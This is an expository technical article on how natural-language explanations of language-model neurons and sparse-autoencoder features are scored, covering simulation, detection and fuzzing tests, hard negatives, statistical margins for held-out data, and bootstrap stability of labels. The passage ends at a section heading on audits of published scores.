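# Testing natural-language explanations of neurons and features: unseen data, hard negatives, repeated sampling and coverage

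## How an explanation is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in plain language what the parts of a neural network respond to. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and then predicts the next token. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but they are unlabeled. For years, people usually labeled a number by looking at the passages that made it large and guessing what they had in common. This is impractical for even a 2019 model like GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards but has 307,200 neurons.

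In May 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in another language model. One call to GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron. Another call predicted the neuron's behaviour from that explanation alone, and the explanation was scored by how well the prediction matched the recorded behaviour. Researchers have since used scores of this kind to choose between ways of prompting GPT-4 and between methods of dividing a network into parts. Whether the scores are reliable enough for these comparisons depends on which passages the explanation was based on, which passages it was tested on, and how the score was calculated.

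### Components and exemplars

A component is any single part of a network that gives one number, its activation, for each token of input. It "fires" on a token when its activation is clearly above zero. The explainer (the model or person that writes the explanation) typically works from text and activations, without information about how much the component affects what the model writes next.

The simplest case is a neuron, which in GPT-2 is one unit of the multilayer perceptron block in each layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire in several unrelated kinds of context, so a short explanation that fits one kind will miss the others.

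Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to get around this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is easy to write down. Let x be the list of numbers that the language model holds for one token at some layer. The autoencoder computes

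z = TopK(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offset b until x̂ lies close to x. Each position in z is one feature, and its value is that feature's activation on the token. So a feature is a component in the same sense as a neuron, and the same explaining procedure applies to it. What differs is the scale and the rarity. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and in the SAEs of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features are active at once, out of 16,000 or more.

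To explain a component, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the component's activation on every token, and select excerpts in which it fires. The excerpts included in the explainer's prompt are called exemplars. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the five with the neuron's highest single-token activations. GPT-4 received them as a list, with one token and its activation per line, and replied with a phrase. Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 for the same work. The two accounts may describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues, who copied the procedure for SAE features, took the 20 strongest excerpts out of 50,000 and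 passed five of those to GPT-4. It returned phrases like "legal terms and court case references" and "parts of individual names, especially last names".

The choice of exemplars affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each to their explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, with the active tokens emphasized. When they used only the exemplars with the strongest activations, the explanations were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower activations. When they sampled exemplars evenly from all levels of activation, some explanations became too broad to mean much. No choice of exemplars is neutral, so a researcher who compares two explainers on different exemplars is also comparing the exemplars.

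### Explain, simulate, correlate

The scoring method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) is the starting point, and most later papers present their methods in contrast to it. The 2023 method has three steps.

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads the exemplars with their activations and writes a short explanation.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some excerpts that the explainer did not see, this time without the activations, and predicts an activation for every token.
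3. Correlate. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the true ones.

The model that makes the predictions is called the scorer (OpenAI calls it the "simulator"), and the method is called simulation. The correlation is the Pearson coefficient, which is the covariance of the two series divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when predictions and true values have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on the units of either series, so the scorer can predict on a scale from 0 to 10 whatever the true range is.

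Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on only ten fragments of 64 tokens, five of them further strongly activating fragments and five random. The score is a pooled correlation, computed once over all 640 pairs of predicted and true activations rather than computed for each fragment and averaged. A scorer can therefore earn a positive score without knowing which tokens within a fragment matter. If it predicted 10 for every token in the strongly activating fragments and 0 for every token in the random ones, it would still score above zero, because activations are higher on average in fragments chosen for high activation.

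Most components fire rarely, so in 640 tokens of random text, all but the most common features will probably show no strong activation, which leaves little to correlate with. OpenAI therefore reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random text ("top-and-random") alongside scores on random text alone. Cunningham and colleagues did the same and found the random-only scores significantly lower, though their SAE features still scored higher than neurons and other baselines. They regard random text as the truer test if the sample is large enough, but they expect a 640-token sample to understate the correlation. A score of 0.5 therefore means different things under the two methods, and readers can't interpret it without knowing which was used.

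The original work also used a more demanding test called ablation scoring. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, this test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs and measures how much the model's output changes. It compares that change with the one caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. A score of 1 means the predicted activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the average. Because ablation scoring takes more compute than correlation, and correlation seemed to track it reasonably well, OpenAI mostly used correlation.

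OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variance on the test tokens (0.8 squared). This fits OpenAI's description of such an explanation as covering most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, a claim that does not extend to its weaker activations.

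A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the neuron may have no simple description, the explainer may have missed a simple one, or the scorer may have failed to apply a good one. Lee and colleagues suspected that low scores reflected both unexplainable neurons and failures of the method, and they showed that presentation alone can change the result. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, they replaced the token-by-token list with plain text followed by a list of the active tokens. The average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, and much of the debate in this literature is over differences of a few hundredths. The gain disappeared when GPT-4 was the explainer.

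The 2023 method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing components and their explanations, runs a modified version of OpenAI's explainer prompt, with changes as late as May 2025. *NeuronScope* (Liu and Miao, 2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's activations into separate meanings and revises each explanation based on how the neuron responds. It too reports its gains as a higher activation correlation.

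### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must predict the activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one component on 100 excerpts, with the form of simulation that works on commercial models, takes about 497,000 input tokens. They also argue that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of its variance comes from whether it fires at all, and an explanation should therefore serve first as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating text.

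In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed two similar tests, detection and fuzzing, that take less compute. They differ mainly in the form of their test items, the examples used to test a finished explanation.

In detection, each item is a whole excerpt with nothing marked. EleutherAI took 50 excerpts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. They added 20 random excerpts in which the feature does not fire. The scorer, Llama 3 70b, received the explanation with five shuffled items at a time and output yes or no for each. It did not have to locate where in the excerpt the feature fires. Scoring 100 items takes about 17,000 input tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what simulation takes.

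In fuzzing, the scorer reads the explanation and judges which items have the right tokens marked. All 70 items come from text that activates the feature, with delimiters around certain tokens. In 50 items, the delimiters enclose the tokens on which the feature fires. In the other 20, they enclose randomly chosen tokens on which it does not fire, as many as the average number of marked tokens per item. A negative item in fuzzing is therefore activating text with the wrong tokens marked, whereas in detection it is text that does not activate the feature.

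Either way the answers are yes or no, and the simplest summary would be the share of correct ones. But with 50 activating items and 20 others, a scorer that says yes to everything gets 71 percent. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the mean of two accuracies, one on the activating items and one on the non-activating items, so the scorer that always says yes gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is also what a coin gets. The correction had work to do in fuzzing. On looking through individual features, EleutherAI found that the scorer largely recognized correct markings and failed badly on the wrong ones, even though the wrong ones were random. They suspected that the task was too hard for the model. That is a fact about the scorer, and it goes into the explanation's score all the same. (The opposite failure, in which something about the way an item was built gives the answer away, is possible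 too.)

Some scorers give a grade instead of a yes or no. Paulo and colleagues tried one that turns the explanation and each excerpt into vectors and measures how similar they are. One could pick a cut-off for these grades and count the correct classifications, but the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random non-activating one. With 50 excerpts of one kind and 20 of the other there are 1,000 such pairs, and if the activating excerpt has the higher grade in 900 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Chance is again 0.5. The AUROC requires no cut-off, so a high value does not by itself provide a rule for classifying a single excerpt.

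### Two ways of getting "stop" wrong

Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". They credit the example to Bills and colleagues, who in turn credit Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that explanations were too broad. The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad because it also covers bus stops and full stops, on which the feature does not fire. EleutherAI's version of the example uses "won't" instead of "can't" and adds an explanation that is too narrow because it mentions only "stop" after "don't".

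Recall is the share of true activations that the explanation predicts. Precision is the share of its predictions that are true. Imagine a detection test with 50 activating excerpts, 30 of them with "don't stop" and 20 with "can't stop". Of the 20 non-activating excerpts, let ten contain "stop" in some other phrase and ten not contain the word at all. A scorer that applies each explanation faultlessly produces these counts:

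| Explanation | Fires, predicted | Fires, missed | Silent, wrongly predicted | Silent, correctly rejected | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The broad explanation fails on precision and the narrow one on recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as the claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the concept. Precision drops when the feature does not fire on *all* the text that fits the explanation, and recall drops when it does not fire *only* on such text. Some work also reports purity, which scores whether a component's high activations are confined to the explained concept. Purity applies the "only" condition to the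 strongest activations, and the broad explanation meets it easily because every strong activation is on "stop".

Replacing the ten excerpts that contain "stop" in some other phrase with random text that lacks the word leaves the narrow explanation's score at 0.80 but raises the broad one's to 1.00 on every measure. The broad explanation now scores higher, although the feature and both explanations are unchanged. The replaced excerpts were hard negatives, which are non-activating examples chosen because they resemble the activating ones.

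Random text contains very few of these hard negatives. According to Paulo and colleagues, an SAE feature fires in less than 0.01 percent of contexts. Suppose that, in a million excerpts, 100 activate the "stop" feature and another 1,000 contain "stop" in some other phrase. The broad explanation then has a precision of 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. But only one non-activating excerpt in a thousand exposes the mistake, so a test with 20 random ones will miss it 98 times in 100 and give a perfect score. The figure of 1,000 is made up, but the conclusion does not depend much on it.

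Simulation has the same weakness. In the strongly activating excerpts, "stop" follows "don't" or "can't", and in a handful of random ones it hardly occurs, so a scorer that predicts a high activation on every "stop" is nearly always right. Gao and colleagues describe the 2023 score as depending disproportionately on recall, and they expected the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. They explain that people tolerate it because measuring precision means running the scorer over a lot of text in which the feature rarely activates, which is extremely expensive with GPT-4.

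Using detection and fuzzing together can reveal some explanations that name the right token but neglect its context. Paulo and colleagues point out that such an explanation can do well on fuzzing and comparatively worse on detection, especially if the token is common. A gap between the two scores is therefore a useful hint, but it appears only if the token occurs in the non-activating excerpts.

### Four questions about a score

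If a paper reports a balanced accuracy of 0.85 for an explanation, a reader will want to know whether the test data were unseen. Leaving the exemplars out of the test, as OpenAI did, is an obvious precaution but not quite enough, because data are held out only if nobody used them to write, revise or select the explanation. In Liu and Miao's method, for example, the explainer rewrites its explanation in response to new activations, so the texts that produced those activations are no longer held out.

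Readers also need to know whether the negatives were hard, because the same explanation can score 1.00 when the negatives are twenty random excerpts and 0.50 when they are twenty excerpts about bus stops.

Scores also depend on chance, because the exemplars and test items are small random samples from larger pools. With 20 non-activating items, changing the answer on one of them moves the balanced accuracy by 0.025. A different set of exemplars might have produced a completely different explanation. A single draw can't show whether another would give a similar score or keep the higher-scoring of two explanations ahead.

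An average score covers only the components that were scored, and some are left out. Cunningham and colleagues skip any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 fragments, which is sensible because there would be too little to explain it from. But there can be many such features. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15 percent of the features in a layer never fired in 10 million tokens of text.

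## What theory guarantees about unseen data and resampling

If an explainer writes 1,000 worthless explanations of one component, and each gets a test item right half the time, most will score about 0.50 on a test of 100 items, but the best will typically score about 0.66. A researcher who keeps that one and reports 0.66 has scored it correctly. But it will drop back to about 0.50 on the next 100 items, because it beat the others only by luck.

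Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this effect can be. They study methods that pick a neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts, mostly in image classifiers. The neuron is a function f(x) that gives its activation on input x, and a concept is a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in x. These methods compute the similarity of the two functions on a collection of inputs, called the probing data, and pick the concept with the highest similarity. This is nearly the same as training a classifier, except that the search is over labels for a fixed network instead of over networks for fixed labels. A concept's score therefore tends to be too high on the data used to choose it, just as a classifier's score tends to be too high on its training data.

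The definitions also cover SAE features and text inputs. For a written explanation, the scorer provides c(x), so any guarantee applies to the explanation paired with that particular scorer.

### A margin that holds for every candidate

Write s(c) for the true similarity of a concept to the neuron, over the whole population of inputs, and ŝ(c) for the similarity measured on n probing items. For a single concept, fixed before anyone looks at the data, let r(δ) be a margin that the difference between the two exceeds with probability at most δ. Yan and colleagues' first theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

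|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept c in C,

where |C| is the number of candidates. The proof is a union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If each candidate gets a failure probability of δ/|C|, the total is at most δ. The margin then holds for all candidates together, and therefore for the chosen one, however the method chose it. It also follows that the chosen concept is at most 2r(δ/|C|) worse than the best one on the list, since at worst the data flatter the winner by one margin and shortchange the best candidate by another.

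The list must be finite, and the probing items must be independent draws from the population. Yan and colleagues add on their project page that the similarity must lie between 0 and 1.

For accuracy measured on n items, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At 95 percent confidence δ is 0.05, so with 100 items and one explanation fixed beforehand the margin is √(3.69/200), or about 0.136. For the best of 1,000 candidates, δ is divided by 1,000 to give 0.00005, and the margin is √(10.60/200), or about 0.230. The same formula gives the other rows here.

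| Candidates tried on the data | Margin with 100 items | Items needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 738 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 3,501 |

The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching a million labels takes less than five times as much data as testing a single label. But 100 items are few for either purpose. With 100 items and 1,000 candidates, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen concept is within 0.46 of the best.

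These margins are also worst cases. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) uses a different inequality for its own tests because Hoeffding's becomes extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. If a fixed explanation gets all 100 items right, an exact binomial calculation puts its error rate below 0.036 with 95 percent confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality only puts it below 0.136.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

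Yan and colleagues derive margins for four other scores. These margins all have the form √(ln(2/δ)/2m) but differ in m, the effective number of items.

| Score | Effective number of items m |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | all n items |
| Precision | items on which the explanation predicts firing |
| Recall | items on which the component fires |
| IoU | items on which either of these is the case |
| AUROC | ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of positive items |

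IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of items on which the component fires and the explanation predicts it, divided by the number on which at least one of the two holds. For precision, recall and IoU the reasoning is that each is simply an accuracy on part of the data. Precision, for instance, ignores every item on which the explanation predicts silence, so those items add nothing to its reliability. (Anyone who consults the paper should know that its names are swapped relative to the ones used here. Yan and colleagues treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, so what they call recall is precision in the table above, and the reverse. Their table also defines the quantities in the denominators as shares of the data, but the derivation in the appendix needs counts.)

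Rare concepts widen the margin of error most for AUROC. In Yan and colleagues' version, the positive items are those that contain the concept, and the neuron's activation ranks them against the rest. If a concept occurs in one of every thousand items, a sample of 10,000 has 10 positive items and 9,990 negative ones, which makes 99,900 pairs to compare. But every pair includes one of the same 10 positive items, so if those 10 happen to be unusual, the whole score is off. The effective number of items is only 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000, or just under 10. The margin is then about 0.43, against 0.014 for accuracy on the same data. In detection, the activating excerpts are the positives and the scorer's grade replaces the activation, but the formula is the same, so the margin is also wide when there are only a handful of activating excerpts.

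Simulations broadly agree with the formulas. Yan and colleagues generated artificial neurons that fire on 5 percent of inputs and concepts of known similarity to them, then repeated each measurement 1,000 times. For a concept present in 5 percent of inputs, AUROC settled faster than precision, recall and IoU. For one present in 0.1 percent, AUROC and precision (which they call "recall") were much worse than the other scores. In another simulation, they picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidate concepts and measured how far its true similarity fell below the highest among the candidates. This shortfall shrank roughly as 1/√n for every score, again fastest for accuracy.

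Accuracy settles quickly in this simulation, but that is not a good reason to use it, because it barely separates a real concept from an empty one. The simulated rare concept describes part of the neuron's behavior fairly well, since the neuron fires on 90 percent of the inputs that contain it. Its accuracy is 0.9508. A concept that never occurs would have an accuracy of 0.95, because the neuron is silent on 95 percent of inputs.

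Yan and colleagues have no formula for correlation, which simulation scoring reports. They found a closed-form rate hard to derive, so they measured it on artificial data and on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The error again fell roughly as 1/√n. AUROC did much better on ResNet-50 than on the artificial data. They suspect this is because they took neurons from the final layer, which serve to tell the image classes apart. The AUROC formula also has to cover components that separate classes much less cleanly.

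### Held-out data and the best of several

Searching through more explanations does not widen the margin of error if the test items play no part in the search. Suppose a method considers 1,000 concepts, or a million, on one set of items and then scores the winner on 100 fresh ones. The choice of winner does not depend on the fresh items, so its margin is 0.136, the same as if it had been the only explanation considered. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give this independence as the reason that a held-out score is a valid estimate of accuracy, one for which a confidence interval can be computed.

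The best-known way to lose the guarantee that held-out data provides is to test many predictors on that data and report only the best. This happens when an explainer writes five explanations per component and the paper reports only the one that scores highest on the test set. With 100 items, choosing among five widens the margin of error from 0.136 to 0.163. If all five explanations were no better than chance (0.5), the best would still score about 0.56 on average.

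This effect is modest, and readers can correct for it if the paper states how many explanations were tried. Splitting the test set into 50 items for choosing an explanation and 50 for scoring it is worse here, because 50 items have a margin of 0.192 even for a fixed explanation. By Hoeffding's formula, the split gives a smaller margin only with more than 40 candidates. A second set of fresh items is a better remedy, and is usually easy to get when the data are ordinary text.

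Revision is harder to correct for than selection, because nobody can list in advance the explanations that a method would have written under other feedback. Dwork and colleagues show how to limit their number. If all the feedback a method receives from the test data fits into k bits, and the explainer's own random choices are held fixed, the method can end at no more than 2^k different explanations, and the union bound applies to those. Suppose a method revises an explanation ten times and is told after each attempt only whether it passed on the same 100 items. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes, so the margin is 0.230, the same as for a search through a thousand labels. If the explainer sees the exact score or the mistaken items, k is larger and the margin soon becomes too wide to be useful.

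*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites evidence that overfitting to a reused test set also happens in practice. At Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, comparing scores on a reused test set with scores on one used only once frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused set. For analysts who can't get fresh data, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that controls access to the held-out set. If the training and held-out scores agree, the algorithm tells the analyst only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns a number with noise deliberately added.

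The guarantee from held-out data requires the test items to be independent. Excerpts from the same document often aren't, so a hundred excerpts from twenty documents may carry little more information than twenty excerpts from separate documents. The guarantee also covers only the population the items were sampled from, so fresh random text does little to expose an explanation that is too broad.

The margin also depends on the mix of excerpts. In EleutherAI's detection test, balanced accuracy gives each of the 20 non-activating excerpts two and a half times the weight of each of the 50 activating ones. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 0.18 for one explanation, compared with 0.16 for 70 equally weighted excerpts. An average over hundreds of components is far steadier, so the margin is mainly a reason for caution when reading individual scores.

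### Explanations in free text

An explainer that writes its own phrases does not choose from a list, so |C|, the number of candidate explanations, seems to be infinite. If its explanations are scored on the same items it used to write them, the theorem as stated gives no guarantee.

Capping the length of the text makes the number of candidates finite again. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, which allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 216. Even so, the margin with 100 items is 1.05, which guarantees nothing because a score between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1. A margin of 0.05 would take about 44,000 items.

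Nearly all of those texts are gibberish that no explainer would write, and the bound pays for them anyway. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, avoid this by letting a language model decide how much each text costs. The idea is easiest to see as a union bound with unequal shares. Instead of δ/|C| for every candidate, give the text h a failure probability of δP(h), where P(h) is the probability of that text under the language model. The shares still add up to no more than δ, even over infinitely many texts, and the margin for h becomes

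√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ))/2n).

A short, natural phrase has a small ln(1/P(h)) and so a narrow margin. (Akinwande and colleagues use a slightly different formula from the same family, PAC-Bayes bounds.) P must be fixed without looking at the data, so an explainer's own probability for its explanation, computed after it has read the exemplars, does not qualify if those exemplars are also the test items.

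The task was to find short texts with which CLIP would sort images into classes, by trying one token after another and keeping whatever worked best on the training images. This is a rare case where we can see how much better texts found by search do on the training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, a search on 20 images per class ended with an error of 0.020 on those images and 0.138 on new ones. The upper bound on the error was 1.675 when based on the count of all texts and 0.634 when based on the language model's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error rose from 0.156 on the training images to 0.367 on new ones. With the full training set, the search on CIFAR-10 hardly overfitted, with errors of 0.023 on the training images and 0.028 on new ones.

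The guarantees remain weak for small samples, which is the case that matters for explanations. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that bounds like those of Akinwande and colleagues are vacuous below about 1,000 examples, and they try to improve them with a better P. They tested this on prompts that had Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a log-probability of −39.6 by itself and −26.9 when the language model first reads a sentence saying that a prompt for detecting hate speech follows. With 160 examples, this change lowered the bound on the error from 0.818 to 0.644. A search for the prompt with the lowest bound found "Is this hate speech?", which has a log-probability of −17.4. Its bound was 0.468, still far above its test error of 0.112.

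With the same log-probabilities and 100 items, the weighted margin above is 0.32 for the most natural of these questions and 0.47 for the least natural. On held-out items, the margin would be 0.136 for either question. The held-out margin doesn't require P or a limit on length if the explanation existed before the test items did.

Some evidence suggests that text overfits less than these bounds allow. When Akinwande and colleagues flipped a growing share of the training labels at random, accuracy fell on the training images as well as on new ones, so the search could not memorize the noise, which a short phrase has little room to encode. But an explainer that reads five exemplars can go wrong without memorizing anything. The exemplars can easily share something by accident, such as a topic or a year, and a natural phrase will describe it.

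### Resampling the probing data

Testing on held-out data measures how well a given explanation performs. Yan and colleagues also ask whether the method would have given the same explanation from different data. Their procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any method that picks concepts from a list.

1. Draw K resamples from the probing data. Each has the same size as the original, and because the drawing is with replacement, some items appear several times and others not at all.
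2. Run the method on every resample and note the concept it picks.
3. Count how often each concept comes up.
4. Put the concepts into a set, the most frequent first, until together they account for at least t of the K runs.

If one concept ranks first in nearly every run, the set contains only that concept. A large set suggests that the single label depends on which data happened to be sampled.

Yan and colleagues applied this to neurons of ResNet-50, with 100 resamples and a threshold of 95, and compared two labeling methods. NetDissect compares the places in an image where the neuron is active with regions that people have marked as showing a concept. CLIP-Dissect needs no marked regions, because it compares the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits each image. NetDissect's labels were more concrete and changed less between resamples, while CLIP-Dissect's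 were more varied and often more abstract ("fostering", "bibliographic"), though for one neuron it found "birding", which NetDissect had missed. The 100 runs added about 30 percent to CLIP-Dissect's running time, measured on another network, since the activations have to be computed only once.

Yan and colleagues suggest that NetDissect is steadier because it uses where in the image the activity occurs. Their results for two other image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base, make this doubtful as a general explanation.

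| Network | Share of runs won by the top concept, CLIP-Dissect | The same, NetDissect | Concepts needed to account for 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | The same, NetDissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

On ConvNeXt-Base the order reverses, and NetDissect's top concept ranks first in only slightly more than a quarter of the runs. Stability depends on both the method and the network, so a method that is stable on one network may not be stable on another.

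### Does the set contain the right concept?

Yan and colleagues also prove a theorem about the probability that the set contains the "desired" concept c*. They call this probability coverage, which is unrelated to how many components a study explained. The theorem assumes that c* is on the list and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds that of every other concept by at least some gap Δ.

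The two assumptions together make c* the highest-scoring concept on the list by definition, but it may still be a poor description. For example, a polysemantic neuron may fit no single concept well, and the theorem would then concern the least bad one.

The next ingredient is p, a bound on the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept. If every measured similarity is within Δ/2 of the truth, c* must come out on top, so one can set r(p/|C|) equal to Δ/2 and solve for p. For accuracy this gives

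p = 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2).

With 1,000 concepts, a gap of 0.05 and 10,000 items, p is about 0.007. With only 5,000 items, the formula gives 3.9, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at about 6,100 items.

From p one gets to the set by counting errors, but the printed formula differs between the main text of the paper and its appendix, and neither version is quite what the argument yields. Suppose that c* is missing from the set. The set accounts for at least t runs, and every one of those picked something other than c*, so at least t runs went wrong. If the runs are independent and each goes wrong with probability at most p, the chance that fewer than t do so is at least

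Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K − i), summed from i = 0 to t − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. That sum is the guarantee. In the main text the sum stops at K − k(S) − 1, where k(S) is the number of runs that the set accounts for. With 100 runs of which the set accounts for 95, this is the chance of at most 4 errors, when up to 94 would be harmless. The result is still a valid lower bound in this example, but it behaves oddly. It shrinks as the set grows and reaches zero for a set that accounts for all the runs, although adding concepts can only make it likelier that c* is among them. The appendix has p and 1 − p the other way round, and so computes the chance that at most 4 runs are right. For p = 0.007 the corrected sum is 1 for all practical purposes, the main text's is 0.999 and the appendix's is practically 0.

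The slip in the formula is easy to repair. The assumption that the runs are independent is a more serious problem, because all the resamples come from the same data. A resample contains on average about 63 percent of the original items, and any two resamples share about 40 percent of the original items. If the original images include too few birds, every resample is likely to include too few as well. Suppose p is 0.9, so that a run could be wrong nine times out of ten. With 100 runs and a threshold of 95, the formula still gives a 94 percent chance that c* is in the set, and with 10,000 runs and a threshold of 9,500 it gives near certainty. This can't be right, because rerunning a method on the same few images doesn't add information that the images lack.

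Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, studied what resampling does to rankings, for instance of hospitals or genes. They show that the standard bootstrap does not recover the true distribution of ranks when some of the items are nearly tied, because the resamples inherit the noise of the original data. For two concepts of equal similarity, fresh data would favour each of them half the time. Resampling starts from whichever happened to be ahead in the original data and tends to repeat that result. It follows from their normal approximation that one concept's share of the runs is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent. In roughly one case in twenty a given concept of the pair gets so few runs that a threshold of 95 leaves it out. With truly independent runs this would happen less than once in 10^22 cases. (Hall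 and Miller assume separate data for each item ranked, whereas concepts compete on the same images, but for two concepts only the difference in similarity counts and the argument carries over.)

An omission rate of one in twenty is respectable for a 95 percent threshold, and Hall and Miller find that the bootstrap gets the width of such intervals roughly right. The sets are therefore useful for describing how unsettled a label is, even though the theorem's near certainty is unfounded.

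The theorem can be repaired, but it then requires more data. A resample carries sampling noise from both the original sample and the resampling, which for accuracy doubles the number of items required. In the example above, 10,000 items are no longer enough for any bound, and 20,000 bring p back to 0.007. Even without independence, the average number of errors can be used to show that c* is missing from the set with probability at most pK/t, or 0.8 percent. With 20,000 items, however, a single run on the whole data would pick the wrong concept with probability below one in ten million, so the set is unnecessary when the assumptions are strong enough to guarantee it.

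Real neurons seem to be far from that situation. The table above implies that runs on ResNet-50 missed the desired concept at least 33 percent of the time on average with CLIP-Dissect and at least 21 percent with NetDissect, because the desired concept can't win more runs than the most frequent one. Close competitors are common in any realistic list of concepts. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect's label for one neuron changed among "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture". For rare concepts, a gap of 0.05 in accuracy is impossible. Two concepts that each occur in 0.1 percent of inputs agree on at least 99.8 percent of them, so their accuracies differ by at most 0.002. With a gap that small, bringing p down to 0.05 with 1,000 candidates would take more than five million items.

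Two alternatives offer weaker guarantees with better support. Hall and Miller recommend resamples much smaller than the original data, which lets near-ties show up as ties but requires choosing a resample size. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) also reruns a selection method on resampled data and returns several answers when the result is close. It guarantees stability, meaning that leaving out a single data point should seldom lead to a completely different selection, but it doesn't guarantee that the right answer is among those returned. Taking the most frequent answer brought only limited gains in stability.

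Free-text explanations are hard to count because a language model may write "legal terms" in one run and "vocabulary of court cases" in the next, and someone has to decide whether these are the same concept. Each run also needs a new call to the explainer, which removes most of the savings that let CLIP-Dissect do 100 runs with little compute. But text is plentiful, so a researcher can give the explainer newly drawn exemplars each time instead of resampling the old ones. If the runs use separate excerpts from different documents, they come much closer to the independent trials that the theorem assumes.

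## Audits of published scores: reused examples and items that give away the answer

Researchers usually collect a component's activating excerpts from one body of text and divide them between the explainer and the scorer. An excerpt used for scoring can therefore come from the same web page as one the explainer saw, or repeat it word for word. Published pipelines have this problem, and they also contain test items whose construction gives away the answer.

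### How pipelines separate exemplars from test items

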